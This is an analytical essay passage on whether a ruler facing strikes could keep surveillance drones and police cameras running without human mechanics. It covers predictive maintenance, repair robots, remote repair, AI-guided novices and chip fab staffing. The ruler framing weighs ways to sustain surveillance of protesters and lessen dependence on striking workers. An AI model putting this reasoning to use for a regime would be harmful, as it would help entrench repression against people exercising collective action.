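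A ruler could use this flexibility to send a small, trusted crew from base to base. He could also have mechanics replace every weak part before a crackdown, so that a strike would take longer to ground his drones. Once the mechanics have stopped work, however, worn parts won't be replaced, even if the forecasts are perfect. Software could use the forecasts to fly a worn drone more gently or keep it on the ground. This might postpone the repair or prevent a crash, but grounding drones would leave fewer for patrols.

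The Pentagon has run into this limit. Luckenbaugh (2026) reports in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* that the department uses one AI tool to identify the parts that most affect readiness and is developing another to find suppliers. Patrick Kelleher, who is responsible for its equipment's readiness, said in May that the department still lacked people to fit the parts and that there was "no short-term fix". New recruits would need training, and a welder just out of school could not easily replace one with 40 years' experience.

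Some jobs are so short of staff that only one or two people can do them. *Military Readiness*, Maurer's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that only two technicians are trained to do one type of maintenance on the B-2 bomber. Forecasting failures could help them plan their time but wouldn't replace them if they resigned.

Shortages of mechanics and parts have helped keep most US military aircraft below their readiness goals. Maurer reports that 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types missed their goals in fiscal year 2024. The Reaper, an armed drone, was one of two types that met their goals in most years since 2015. The poor record of crewed aircraft may make armed drones seem harder to keep ready than they are, though the Reaper has large maintenance crews.

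Predictive maintenance can also use up spare parts faster. Mechanics normally hand in a part after it breaks, and a depot repairs it for reuse. Replacing parts earlier means they need spares sooner. GAO reported in 2022 that the Air Force had chosen certain components of its KC-135 refuelling aircraft for predictive maintenance because it had plenty of spares, but had none left after three years. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (June 2026) reported that the refuelling fleet had consistently fallen below its availability standards in recent years, and that officials were concerned about frequent part failures and inadequate supply chains. The forecasts may still have been accurate, but even an accurate forecast is of little use without a spare part.

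### Whether planned work is easier for robots

Planned replacement might eventually help a ruler do without mechanics by making the work simple enough for robots. GAO gives the example of a tyre that fails at speed and damages the suspension. Replacing the tyre beforehand is a standard job, and the part and tools can be ready. After the failure, someone has to find out what else is broken and decide how to repair it. A robot that can only change wheels on an undamaged vehicle could do the planned job but not the emergency repair.

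Robots would also make false alarms less expensive if the robots were cheap to run. They could remove all 59 flagged motors, test them and return the healthy ones to service. The ruler would need enough spares to keep the drones flying during the tests, and the robots would have to avoid damaging healthy motors.

This approach works only for failures that the forecasts catch. In 2022, the Navy aimed to cut reactive work on its F/A-18 fighters from 40 percent of maintenance in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. For one class of destroyers, it aimed to cut reactive work from 55 to 38 percent. Even if the Navy met these goals, unexpected failures would still cause a fifth of the work on the fighters and more than a third of the work on the destroyers.

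Planned work can also turn into unplanned work once mechanics open the machine. According to Maurer, Air Force officials cited previously unknown problems, such as corrosion and cracks, as a major cause of delays at repair depots. Mechanics then need extra parts and an engineer's approval before they can continue. A ruler with cheap drones could scrap any with unexpected damage, so that robots only had to do planned replacements, as long as factories kept supplying new drones.

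## Robots that inspect, diagnose and repair hardware

Predicting that a motor will fail helps only if someone can replace it. Robots may eventually do this, but so far they are much better at inspecting machines than repairing them.

### The steps of a repair

When a police camera on a pole stops turning, monitoring software can detect the problem within seconds. The camera then has to be inspected, perhaps by a drone. The repairer has to locate the fault, which could be a dead motor, a broken cable or a rusty bearing. They then have to get up the pole, open the housing and move cables out of the way before they can replace or mend the broken part. Finally, someone has to show that the camera is safe to use by checking that it turns, keeps out the rain and won't fall on anyone.

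Companies already sell inspection robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots can do without human control, describes a $45,000 underwater vehicle that can film pipes 300 metres down, a job that would otherwise require divers or a remotely operated vehicle. It also describes a flying drone that inspects boilers, cooling towers and mine shafts. Four-legged robots can cross rough ground, but even the best run for only about two hours on a battery.

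Inspection is ahead of repair mainly because it tolerates small errors. As Rivière and Denain point out, a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Moving around also involves no contact forces, so skills learned in simulation carry over better to the real world. A repair robot that strips a screw head adds a second fault, whereas an inspection robot that takes a blurred photograph can take another.

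### What makes repair hard

Most factory robots repeat a fixed routine on new, identical parts, while a repair robot has to handle parts that are worn, bent, dirty or stuck. A mechanic loosening a rusty bolt can feel whether the bolt is starting to turn or its head is starting to strip, but a camera may not show the difference until the head is damaged. If the bolt won't move, the mechanic can try oil, heat or a drill. A robot would have to decide when to switch methods and be able to carry out each one.

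Cables are difficult for robots to handle because they bend, sag and hide whatever is behind them. Rivière and Denain found one robot that plugged in four kinds of rigid connector with 100 percent success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots attach flexible cables to battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. But in both cases the ports were easy to reach. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer, where space is cramped and the view is poor.

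Two drones that hit the same wall may break in different ways, so a repair robot needs to cope with objects and places that were not in its training, an ability roboticists call transfer. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer the main bottleneck. The most reliable robots they describe do simple jobs, mostly in surroundings that hardly change.

| Robot | Job | Success rate | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
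| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | Uniform items |
| Amazon's Vulcan | Picking and storing warehouse goods | Over 99% (roboticists' estimate for such robots) | People handle the items it can't |
| Figure's humanoid | Sorting parcels for an hour | 95% (company's claim) | Four times slower than a worker |
| ByteDance's GR-RL | Threading shoelaces | 83% | Five times slower than a person, with no test on new shoes |

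A repair combines many such actions. To replace the camera's motor, a robot might have to open the housing, unplug a cable, remove four screws and lift out the motor, then reverse these steps to install the new one. That makes 14 actions, and a robot that stops partway leaves the camera disassembled. If the robot gets each action right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job only 49 percent of the time. At 99 percent per action, it completes the job 87 percent of the time.

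### Whether robots need a sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, the method Figure and Tesla had chosen. People depend on touch, which video doesn't record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a Swedish laboratory experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

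Brooks expects that collecting more video won't help. He thinks machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers already knew how to turn these into a form that a computer could learn from. For example, they divide a speech recording into short slices and frequency bands. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. He also objects that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Brooks has a financial interest in the debate, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and seeks money from investors who are excited about humanoids.

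Evidence against part of his case came three months later. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks that he thought current methods could not do. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. They completed the hardest task in three of the five categories, and most tasks required less than nine hours of training data. A comparison model with no earlier training on robot data completed none of the tasks.

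The robots used cameras and simple pincer grippers. Holson had expected some of the tasks to require force sensors or hands with many fingers, but later admitted "I was wrong on all those counts", according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He still regards reliability and safety as the main obstacles, and cautions that Waymo was testing self-driving cars on roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

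Vision can replace touch in more tasks than Holson expected, but the results are weaker evidence about repair. The robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time on average. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. Repeated attempts would help with some jobs. A robot with a 52 percent chance of success would succeed within three independent tries 89 percent of the time, provided a failed try did no harm. Retrying may not help with a rusty bolt, because the first failure may ruin the second attempt.

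The match experiment is also less discouraging for a ruler than it seems, because a slow robot would be tolerable if it could finish the job. The woman did eventually light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand. A robot that works at a quarter of a mechanic's speed for 20 hours a day does five hours of a mechanic's work, more than half of an eight-hour shift.

Experts disagree about how soon robots will improve. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips for robots, said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

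Demonstrations can also mislead if a person is secretly or partly in control. A trained model controlled the robots in Physical Intelligence's tests, but Rivière and Denain judged that 1X's Neo humanoid did not appear to be autonomous in a video of it watering plants. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months but said that many unusual situations required a person to take control remotely. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot in a newer trial worked by itself 92 percent of the time. At that rate, it would need about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift.

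### Repair robots in data centres

In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft researchers proposed data centres in which software would order repairs and robots would carry them out. They began by building robots for repair work on transceivers, the small plug-in devices that connect computers to optical cables.

When a connection fails, technicians usually start by unplugging the transceiver and plugging it back in, which often works. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the end of the cable. Next they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch. This routine reduces the need for diagnosis because the early steps take little effort, so technicians can try them in order until the connection works. A robot could do the same.

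One prototype robot gently moves neighbouring cables aside and pulls out the transceiver. Another detaches the cable, inspects both parts, cleans them and puts them back together. It can inspect an eight-fibre cable in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. Repairs by technicians usually take days from the first report. Hong and colleagues report these times but no success rates.

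People still do several jobs. They help the cleaning robot when it can't confirm that a part is clean, and they lay new cables, which the researchers had not yet tried to automate. The researchers rated automation from Level 0, where technicians do everything, to Level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. Their own robots were between Level 2, where a person supervises specialised tasks, and Level 3, where robots complete whole tasks with limited supervision. They thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away.

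They also expected the later levels to be easier once robots had reached Level 2. That may be too optimistic, because the repairs left until last will be the rare and awkward ones. But robots don't have to be perfect to be useful, because technicians who move one cable can disturb others. Microsoft's sealed seabed data centre avoided that danger. Microsoft researchers have studied how robots can handle transceivers among cluttered cables, but the company still describes self-maintaining data centres as a goal.

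### Satellites and armies

Human mechanics cannot reach satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. DARPA's *RSGS* says that their owners therefore pay for redundant systems and as much fuel as possible. The agency's Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites programme is meant to offer an alternative, a spacecraft with robotic arms and interchangeable tools. It could inspect satellites, deal with some mechanical faults and install new equipment.

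DARPA's Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites programme began in 2017, but its first contractor left two years later, according to *DARPA readies robotic deep-space repair satellite for 2026 launch* (2026). The spacecraft launched on 21 July 2026. DVIDS's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit* (2026) reports that it will take about a year to reach its working orbit, so it has not yet serviced any satellites. The mission will still need human labour, as NASA says in Wouters's *Robotic Servicing Mission Launches with NASA Support* that it is supplying a team of robot operators to support the most technical procedures.

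No military trial of a robot repairing vehicles or drones in the field appears to be public. The US military has publicised other uses for robots on the ground. In October, Terrill (2026) reported on the Army's search for jobs that humanoids could do, in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*. In December, Peck (2026) reported on trials planned for a camp in Minnesota, in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*. Autonomous earthmoving machines can rebuild damaged runways, according to an enthusiastic article in Military Embedded Systems, *The military’s real AI revolution is happening in the dirt* (2026).

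The Army uses AI to help mechanics with maintenance, but soldiers still do the hands-on work. Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) quotes an official, Nicholaus Saacks, who hopes the tool will take "cognitive and administrative burden off the soldiers".

### Designing machines that robots can repair

Instead of improving the robot, engineers can also make the hardware easier to repair by building it from replaceable modules, which are parts designed to be swapped whole. If the motor, bearing and electronics of the police camera form one module with a single plug and latch, the robot doesn't have to find out which of them failed. The 14 actions might shrink to four: release the latch, remove the old module, insert the new one and close the latch. At 95 percent success per action, the robot would complete 81 percent of repairs instead of 49 percent.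 At 99 percent success per action, it would complete 96 percent.

Standard shapes help for the same reason. Hong and colleagues report that data centres use tens of different transceiver designs. The electrical connections follow a standard, but the end that people grip varies in shape, material and stiffness. A robot has to recognise each variation and adjust its grip, though people hardly notice the differences. The researchers want manufacturers to reduce the variety. A ruler buying a new fleet of drones could demand standard shapes, but his older machines would still need mechanics.

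Modules also have drawbacks. Replacing a whole camera head because of a worn bearing removes a working motor along with the bad part. The plug and latch can break, and after a crash the frame may be too bent to release the module. Someone also has to repair the old module or build another.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes that robots will service data-centre satellites built from replaceable modules. It estimates that each megawatt of capacity would require about 70 interventions a year to deal with random failures and parts at the end of their lives. A gigawatt would require about 190 a day. The paper concludes that, even with robots swapping the modules, an operation of that size would need warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff.

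DARPA's spacecraft applies a similar idea to satellites not designed for servicing. One of its jobs will be to attach small propulsion modules to working satellites, which can extend their lives by years. Adding a module avoids having to open an old satellite and repair the parts inside.

### Discarding damaged machines

A ruler could also replace broken machines instead of repairing them. This suits cheap drones better than large camera towers, and it avoids diagnosis, stuck bolts and most testing of repaired equipment, but it requires a supply of new machines.

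In the earlier example, 200 drones fly continuously and each fails once in 100 hours. If a replacement is always ready, the fleet has two failures an hour, or 17,520 a year. Repairing them at five hours each takes about 88,000 hours, or 49 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours a year. Suppose the ruler scraps every failed drone instead, and a worker can assemble a new one in two hours. Assembly then takes about 35,000 hours a year, or roughly 20 jobs. Disposal reduces the labour only because assembling a drone takes less time than repairing one. The 20 jobs don't include the people who make the motors, batteries and chips.

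Ukraine's mass use of cheap drones shifts work from repair to production, since an attack drone that has exploded needs no repair but people in factories and assembly shops have to make its replacement.

Ukraine still needs people to repair and modify drones near the fighting, in the workshops and repair vans that CSIS described. Even cheap drones can be worth repairing if they return from their missions. The workshops probably also save time when Russian forces change tactics. If those forces can counter an innovation within days, a drone may be out of date before it arrives from the factory, but an engineer near the front can change its radio or software without waiting for the next batch.

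Moving work to a factory can still help a ruler, because the factory can be far from the protests and its workers can build up a stock of drones in advance. The fleet in the example uses 1,460 drones a month, so a reserve of that size would cover a month-long strike by assembly workers. The reserve is less useful if its batteries deteriorate or the opponent learns how to defeat that drone model.

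### Who repairs the repair robots

Repair robots also wear out, and their hands may be a particular problem if Brooks is right that jointed fingers don't last long in industrial use. For now, military robots give soldiers more work to learn. HDT Robotics (2026) announced that soldiers would train to operate and maintain its Hunter WOLF ground vehicle, which it built from commercially available components to simplify field maintenance.

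Suppose a ruler employs 100 technicians and replaces them with robots that each do half a technician's work. He needs 200 robots. If one technician can look after 20 of them, he also needs ten technicians:

technicians still needed = 100 ÷ (0.5 × 20) = 10

The saving depends heavily on how much attention each robot requires. If a technician can look after only two robots, the ruler still needs 100 technicians for 200 robots and saves no labour. Hong and colleagues want to avoid turning data-centre technicians into robot technicians. They prefer several small robots with common parts to one large humanoid, partly because small robots are easier to repair.

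The obvious way to replace the last ten technicians is to have robots repair each other. Doing ten technicians' work takes 20 more robots, which create work for one more technician, and so on. In total, the ruler needs about 22 extra robots, which raises the number from 200 to about 222. Adding these robots is a minor problem compared with making them able to do every kind of repair that a robot might need. If they can do only 90 percent of the work on other robots, the ruler needs about 220 robots and still needs one technician for the jobs that no robot can do.

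To eliminate that last technician, engineers would have to design robots that other robots can take apart completely, with modules small and simple enough for a robot to handle. The robots would also have to recover from unfamiliar damage, such as a jammed arm that blocks its own latch, or safely scrap the damaged robot. Another machine would then have to test each repaired robot, because one with a slightly misaligned hand might otherwise return to work and damage every drone it touched.

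Some newer robots can keep working despite damage. Rivière and Denain describe a control system from SkildAI that adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs. Adapting this way makes repairs less urgent, but it doesn't help if a faulty software update stops all 222 robots on the same morning. To recover without human help, the ruler would need an AI system that could repair the software remotely, or a second group of robots with different software that could reset the first.

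The robots also need spare modules. If they scrap whatever they can't repair and each robot lasts two years on average, a force of 222 needs 111 new robots a year. The last technician could then leave the base, but people would still have to build the replacements unless machines also ran the robot factory and made its parts.

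## Repair guided from a distance

A robot that can't repair a machine by itself may be able to do it if a person controls the robot remotely. Someone with no training as a mechanic may also be able to make the repair if an expert or an AI system explains each step. Both methods could let a ruler keep his machines working with fewer skilled people near them.

### Three ways to repair from far away

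Suppose the motor of a pole-mounted police camera has failed again. In teleoperation, a technician in another city moves a robot's arms and watches through its cameras. Nobody has to be at the pole, but the repair still takes a technician's skill. In a repair guided by a distant expert, a police officer climbs the pole with a screwdriver and a phone, and the technician tells him what to do. The officer has to be there but doesn't need the technician's expertise. If an AI system gives the instructions instead, the repair needs no human expert.

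If technicians went on strike, teleoperation and expert guidance would both stop, but AI-guided repairs could continue as long as police officers were willing to climb poles and the AI's advice was good enough.

### What an operator loses by working through a robot

A signal relayed by a satellite in geosynchronous orbit takes about a quarter of a second to arrive. If a robot's hand touches something it shouldn't, the picture takes that long to reach the operator, and the command to stop takes just as long to get back. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a hand moving at 5 centimetres a second travels another 2.4 centimetres before it stops. Voyager 1's engineers could move code while waiting nearly two days for each reply, but a delay that long would make it hopeless to guide a robot turning a screw.

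Operators also lose much of their sense of touch and their freedom to look around. Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues, in *Assessing Tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*, measured the effect on a nuclear inspection job. Seven people, six of them trained operators, searched the floor of a sealed cabinet for simulated contamination. A search by hand took 96 seconds on average, and nobody missed a contaminated spot. A search with a robot arm took 199 seconds, the sensor hit the floor about four times per search, and people missed a spot in some trials.

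The operators stood half a metre from the cabinet and could see into it, so distance can't explain this result. They struggled to judge how far the sensor was from the floor, and the controls were too coarse to let them feel a light contact. The control handle also resisted in the same way whether the robot had hit something or the handle had reached the end of its range. The experiment was small and tested only one commercial system, so the doubled time is a rough guide.

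A slow robot can still save labour if it spares the technician a journey. If a technician needs one hour to fix a camera and three hours to drive there and back, a remote repair that takes two hours halves the technician's time. But the robot must already be at the camera or be able to get there without help.

The communication link is a new point of failure. If the robot and the link each work 95 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both are available only about 90 percent of the time. An opponent who jams or cuts the link can stop every remote repair at once. A ruler who shuts down the internet during a protest would have to keep a separate network for his repair robots, and someone would have to maintain that network.

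### Refitting a fusion reactor by remote control

The Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion reactor in England, has one of the longest records of remote repair. Experiments in 1997 left the inside of the reactor too radioactive for people to enter for about a year. *The Remote Exchange of the JET Divertor* (Pick, 1999) describes how operators then used a two-armed robot on the end of a 10-metre boom to replace the divertor, which handles the reactor's exhaust. They removed 144 modules and about 1,500 bolts, none of which seized, and installed the new modules. The planners had allowed four months for the shutdown, and the planned work went to schedule.

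JET's designers had prepared for this from the start. The tiles came in modules that a robot could swap whole, and the tools had features that guided each module into place. Operators rehearsed the work, including what to do if a bolt jammed, in a full-size model of the reactor. The robot copied an operator's hand movements and let the operator feel some of the resistance.

The operators also did unplanned jobs. One instrument had shifted by 40 millimetres and blocked the modules beside it, so they inspected it with a small camera, adapted some tools and worked it free. Pick argued that a more automated system could not have attempted most of the unplanned jobs. He was judging the robots of 1999, but robots are still weakest at unplanned jobs.

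Remote handling took people out of the reactor but did not greatly reduce the number employed. *Remote Handling Operator Training at JET* (Collins, Wilkinson and Thomas, 2013) reports that each shift needed five people to run the robot and its two booms, plus three part-time helpers for loading. JET trained 19 people to cover two shifts a day, six days a week, in 2012. Two years earlier, it had needed 25 people to work seven days a week. The technicians who operated the equipment also maintained it, and Pick reports that people in pressurised suits could enter the boom's enclosure to make repairs.

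The most skilled job was controlling the robot's arms. Most people could do it under constant supervision after three to six weeks of training, but becoming a fully experienced operator took up to two years, and only about one trainee in three succeeded. If each trainee has the same odds, a ruler who wanted a 95 percent chance of at least one fully experienced operator would have to train eight people.

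Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance*, timed the installation of 50 wall tiles at JET in 2011. Only three people were qualified to do the work. Unplanned actions, such as repeated attempts and extra inspections, took 30 percent of the time. The longest delay lasted 28 minutes because the operator took so long to discover what was wrong, though the mounting needed only a small adjustment. Boessenkool and colleagues say that remote work generally takes longer than similar work by hand, but they had no hands-on installations to compare it with.

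Remote repair equipment also needs work. JET has now closed, and operators are preparing to remove more than 4,000 tiles and components from it. World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET* reports that upgrading the remote system took more than 400,000 hours, or over 220 years of full-time work for one person. Even good remote equipment does not always eliminate hands-on work. *JET work effort data collection for ITER operational radiation exposure optimization* (2018) reports that the planners of ITER, a larger fusion reactor under construction in France, consider some of it unavoidable.

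### Melted fuel at Fukushima

Remote work is harder at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan than it was at JET, where operators knew what the inside of the reactor looked like. The 2011 accident at Fukushima melted the fuel and left debris and obstacles in places people can't enter.

Zaobao's *日本福岛核电站燃料碎片取出作业推迟 报废前景不明* reports that TEPCO, which owns the Fukushima nuclear plant, planned to start retrieving fuel debris with a remote-controlled arm in 2021. The arm wasn't ready, so TEPCO used a simpler device that worked like a fishing rod. Problems with the order of the device's pipes and with its cameras delayed the first attempt by several months, according to The Independent. Nuclear Engineering International reported that work stopped in September 2024 after two cameras failed. By 2025, two retrievals had recovered about 0.9 grams of the roughly 880 tonnes of debris. They were meant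 only to collect samples, so the amount doesn't show how fast robots could clear the reactor. Full-scale removal was due to begin in the early 2030s but will now start in fiscal year 2037 or later.

The new arm is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) describes how it was supposed to improve on the fishing rod, which workers had to adjust by hand on site. Operators in a distant control room run movement programs tested on full-size models, and a virtual model shows them where the arm is. They can still bring the arm back if every camera fails.

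A second, two-armed robot changes the arm's tools and cameras. The cameras will need replacing during the job because they can't survive the planned radiation dose. TEPCO also monitors the current in the motors so that it can withdraw the arm before a part fails.

In July 2026, during final checks, a brake in one of the arm's joints would not release. The electrical system was fine, so TEPCO concluded that the fault was mechanical and that the motor needed replacing. Engineers had replaced that joint's drive during earlier maintenance, and it had passed its tests. The arm entered the reactor on 2 October after four postponements, according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the investigation should take about half a year.

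Repairing a surveillance camera doesn't require a robot this elaborate, but teleoperation has a weakness that matters to a ruler. When the robot breaks, the operator's skill is useless until somebody repairs the robot.

### A help line for howitzers

Guiding a person avoids most of these problems, because the person on site can use their hands and look behind things. The US Army has done this for Ukraine since 2022. Militarnyi's *United States sets up “support helpline” for the Ukrainian Armed Forces artillerymen* explains that NATO countries could not send soldiers into Ukraine to help with repairs. American and allied troops and specialists therefore gave advice from Poland. They used secure video and chat to guide Ukrainians through maintaining weapons that might be unfamiliar to them, according to the US Army.

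Howitzers were a frequent subject. In January 2023, The Independent's *How to fix a howitzer* reported that the team had grown from just over 50 members a few months earlier and would soon have 150. The number of encrypted chat lines had risen from about 11 to 38. At its planned size, the team would have about four people per line, roughly as many as before. The number of lines doesn't measure the number of repairs, but these figures give no sign that each expert had more work as demand grew.

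By October 2024, the Army had seven stations for this work. Defense News' *How the US Army is helping Ukraine with front line repairs* (2024) reports that the equipment ranged from howitzers to tanks, and that the advisers had the same machines on hand as the Ukrainians. Repairs took from hours to weeks. An officer at one station said the Ukrainians could fix equipment near the front "just with some backup support on the telephone".

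Some repairs needed new parts as well as advice. The U.S. Army's *Ukraine defense official receives briefing on 405th AFSB tele-maintenance program* says the team in Poland also ordered spares and assembled packages of parts and supplies. The arrangement let some of the experts work from outside Ukraine, but people in Ukraine still did the repairs and parts still had to be sent to them.

The Army has since adopted the method for its own units. In the Pacific, remote experts help soldiers find the cause of a fault and decide whether to make a temporary repair, wait for a part or manufacture one, according to the U.S. Army's *Tele-Maintenance at the Tactical Edge*.

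### Whether AI can turn novices into technicians

The Ukrainian crews were soldiers who already worked with weapons. A ruler whose mechanics have walked out might have to rely on people who know much less, and he might have no experts to guide them by phone.

AI systems have been trained on far more manuals than any mechanic has read, but repair also depends on tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that people gain from practice. An AI guide can warn a novice not to snap a rusty bolt, but the novice still has to feel when the bolt is about to break.

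In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with hands-on work in a different field. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without human guidance.

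Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. People who had it got further through the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the range (0.74 to 2.62) includes the possibility of no benefit. People who used AI more did not do better. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

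Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may pick up tacit knowledge more easily from a demonstration than from text. An AI guide that watched through a camera and highlighted the right screw on a smart-glasses display might therefore do better than a chatbot. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models often had to give advice without an image.

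The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. Repair may also be easier to guide than this laboratory work. The participants had to work out which method and materials to use, whereas a novice replacing a camera's motor can have the right part and a tested procedure, and will soon see whether the camera turns. The trial is a reason to doubt that access to a capable chatbot is enough to make someone a technician, but it is much weaker evidence about a guide designed for one type of drone.

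### Easier to replace on site, harder to replace at a distance

Guidance may hardly reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Suppose he has 100 trained mechanics and replaces them with guided novices who take 25 percent longer over each repair. He now needs 125 people on site. If each of them spends 8 percent of the time talking to an expert, he also needs ten experts:

experts needed = 125 × 0.08 = 10

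The total has risen from 100 to 135, but the ruler may still be safer. If guided novices can start within weeks, he can dismiss striking mechanics and keep the fleet flying, even if a fully trained mechanic takes a year to replace. JET's training times show how large the difference can be, since people there could work under supervision within weeks but took up to two years to become experts. (In the extreme case, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has imagined, AI systems direct human workers through earpieces.)

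The ruler can also be more selective about distant experts than about local mechanics. Ten loyal people are easier to find than 100, and they can all work in one guarded building. He could hire them abroad, where they are less likely to have friends among the protesters. The Americans in Poland kept howitzers firing in a country they never had to enter. But foreign help can end when a foreign government changes its policy.

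The ten experts, however, have more power than ten of the mechanics had. If five experts quit and the others have no time to spare, the ruler loses half of his repairs, compared with 5 percent when five of the 100 mechanics quit. The experts would also be harder to replace, especially if they operate robots as well as give advice. At JET in 2011, a dispute with three people could have stopped the most skilled work.

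A capable AI guide would remove this weakness, as long as somebody or something kept the AI working. Without such a guide, the ruler could rely less on the experts by letting the novices learn from them. A novice who has done enough guided repairs needs to call the experts less often, but by then he has become a mechanic, and the ruler again depends on someone who takes a long time to replace. The ruler could prevent this by moving novices from job to job before they learn too much, but repairs would be slower and the novices would call the experts more often.

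## Why chip factories still need large skilled workforces

Repair robots and guided novices both need spare parts, and many of those parts contain computer chips. Nobody can repair a broken chip on site, so a replacement has to come from a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Fabs are among the most automated factories in the world, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies, still employs more than 90,000 people.

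### How a wafer becomes chips

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. One machine coats it with a film and another covers the film with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto that layer, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Other machines add atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity, polish the surface and wash it. The cycle then repeats, and an advanced wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months before a saw cuts it into hundreds of chips.

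People hardly touch the wafer during this time. An automated transport system carries it between machines in a closed box, and software determines where it goes next. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes extending this system to connect separate fab areas and using AI to schedule the machines.

The difficulty is keeping a thousand steps almost perfect at once. If each step leaves a chip undamaged 99.99 percent of the time, the share of chips that work at the end is

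0.9999^1000 = 0.90, or 90 percent.

If a chip goes through 1,000 manufacturing steps and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of the chips work. The machines, which the industry calls tools, gradually become less reliable as their parts wear and deposits build up inside them.

### What people do in an automated fab

An etching tool removes material with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also eats into the tool's own parts. Technicians regularly have to stop the tool, open its chamber, replace the worn parts, clean the walls and seal it again. Even when reassembled correctly, a clean chamber may etch at a slightly different speed from a dirty one, so technicians must then requalify the tool by running test wafers and measuring them until it performs as it did before.

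Chip factories need engineers to trace defects. If the chips near the edge of some wafers fail, an engineer compares the histories of the bad wafers and may find that they all passed through the same chamber. If those wafers also shared a batch of cleaning fluid, the engineer has to design a test to tell which caused the failures. Process engineers adjust temperatures, gas flows and times, knowing that a change that improves one step can cause problems fifty steps later.

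Other staff handle chemicals, some of which are poisonous or catch fire on contact with air. They connect new supplies, check for leaks and maintain the pumps that carry away waste gas. When a new tool arrives, a team has to connect it to power, gas, water and vacuum lines, align it, and make its results match those of the tools already there.

Fabs run day and night, so each post takes about five people. A person who works 1,800 hours a year covers only about a fifth of the year's 8,760 hours. A fab that needs 300 people on duty at all times therefore has to employ 1,460, plus everyone who works only during the day.

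### TSMC's staff

TSMC's workforce has grown quickly, as its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 show.

| Staff | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 7,861 | 9,582 | 22% |
| Professionals | 36,807 | 44,690 | 21% |
| Assistant engineers and clerks | 9,235 | 11,368 | 23% |
| Technicians | 22,575 | 24,917 | 10% |
| Total | 76,478 | 90,557 | 18% |

Professionals, including engineers, make up 49 percent of the staff, and technicians make up 28 percent. The number of technicians grew half as fast as the number of professionals. Automation of routine work could explain the difference, but so could extra hiring for research.

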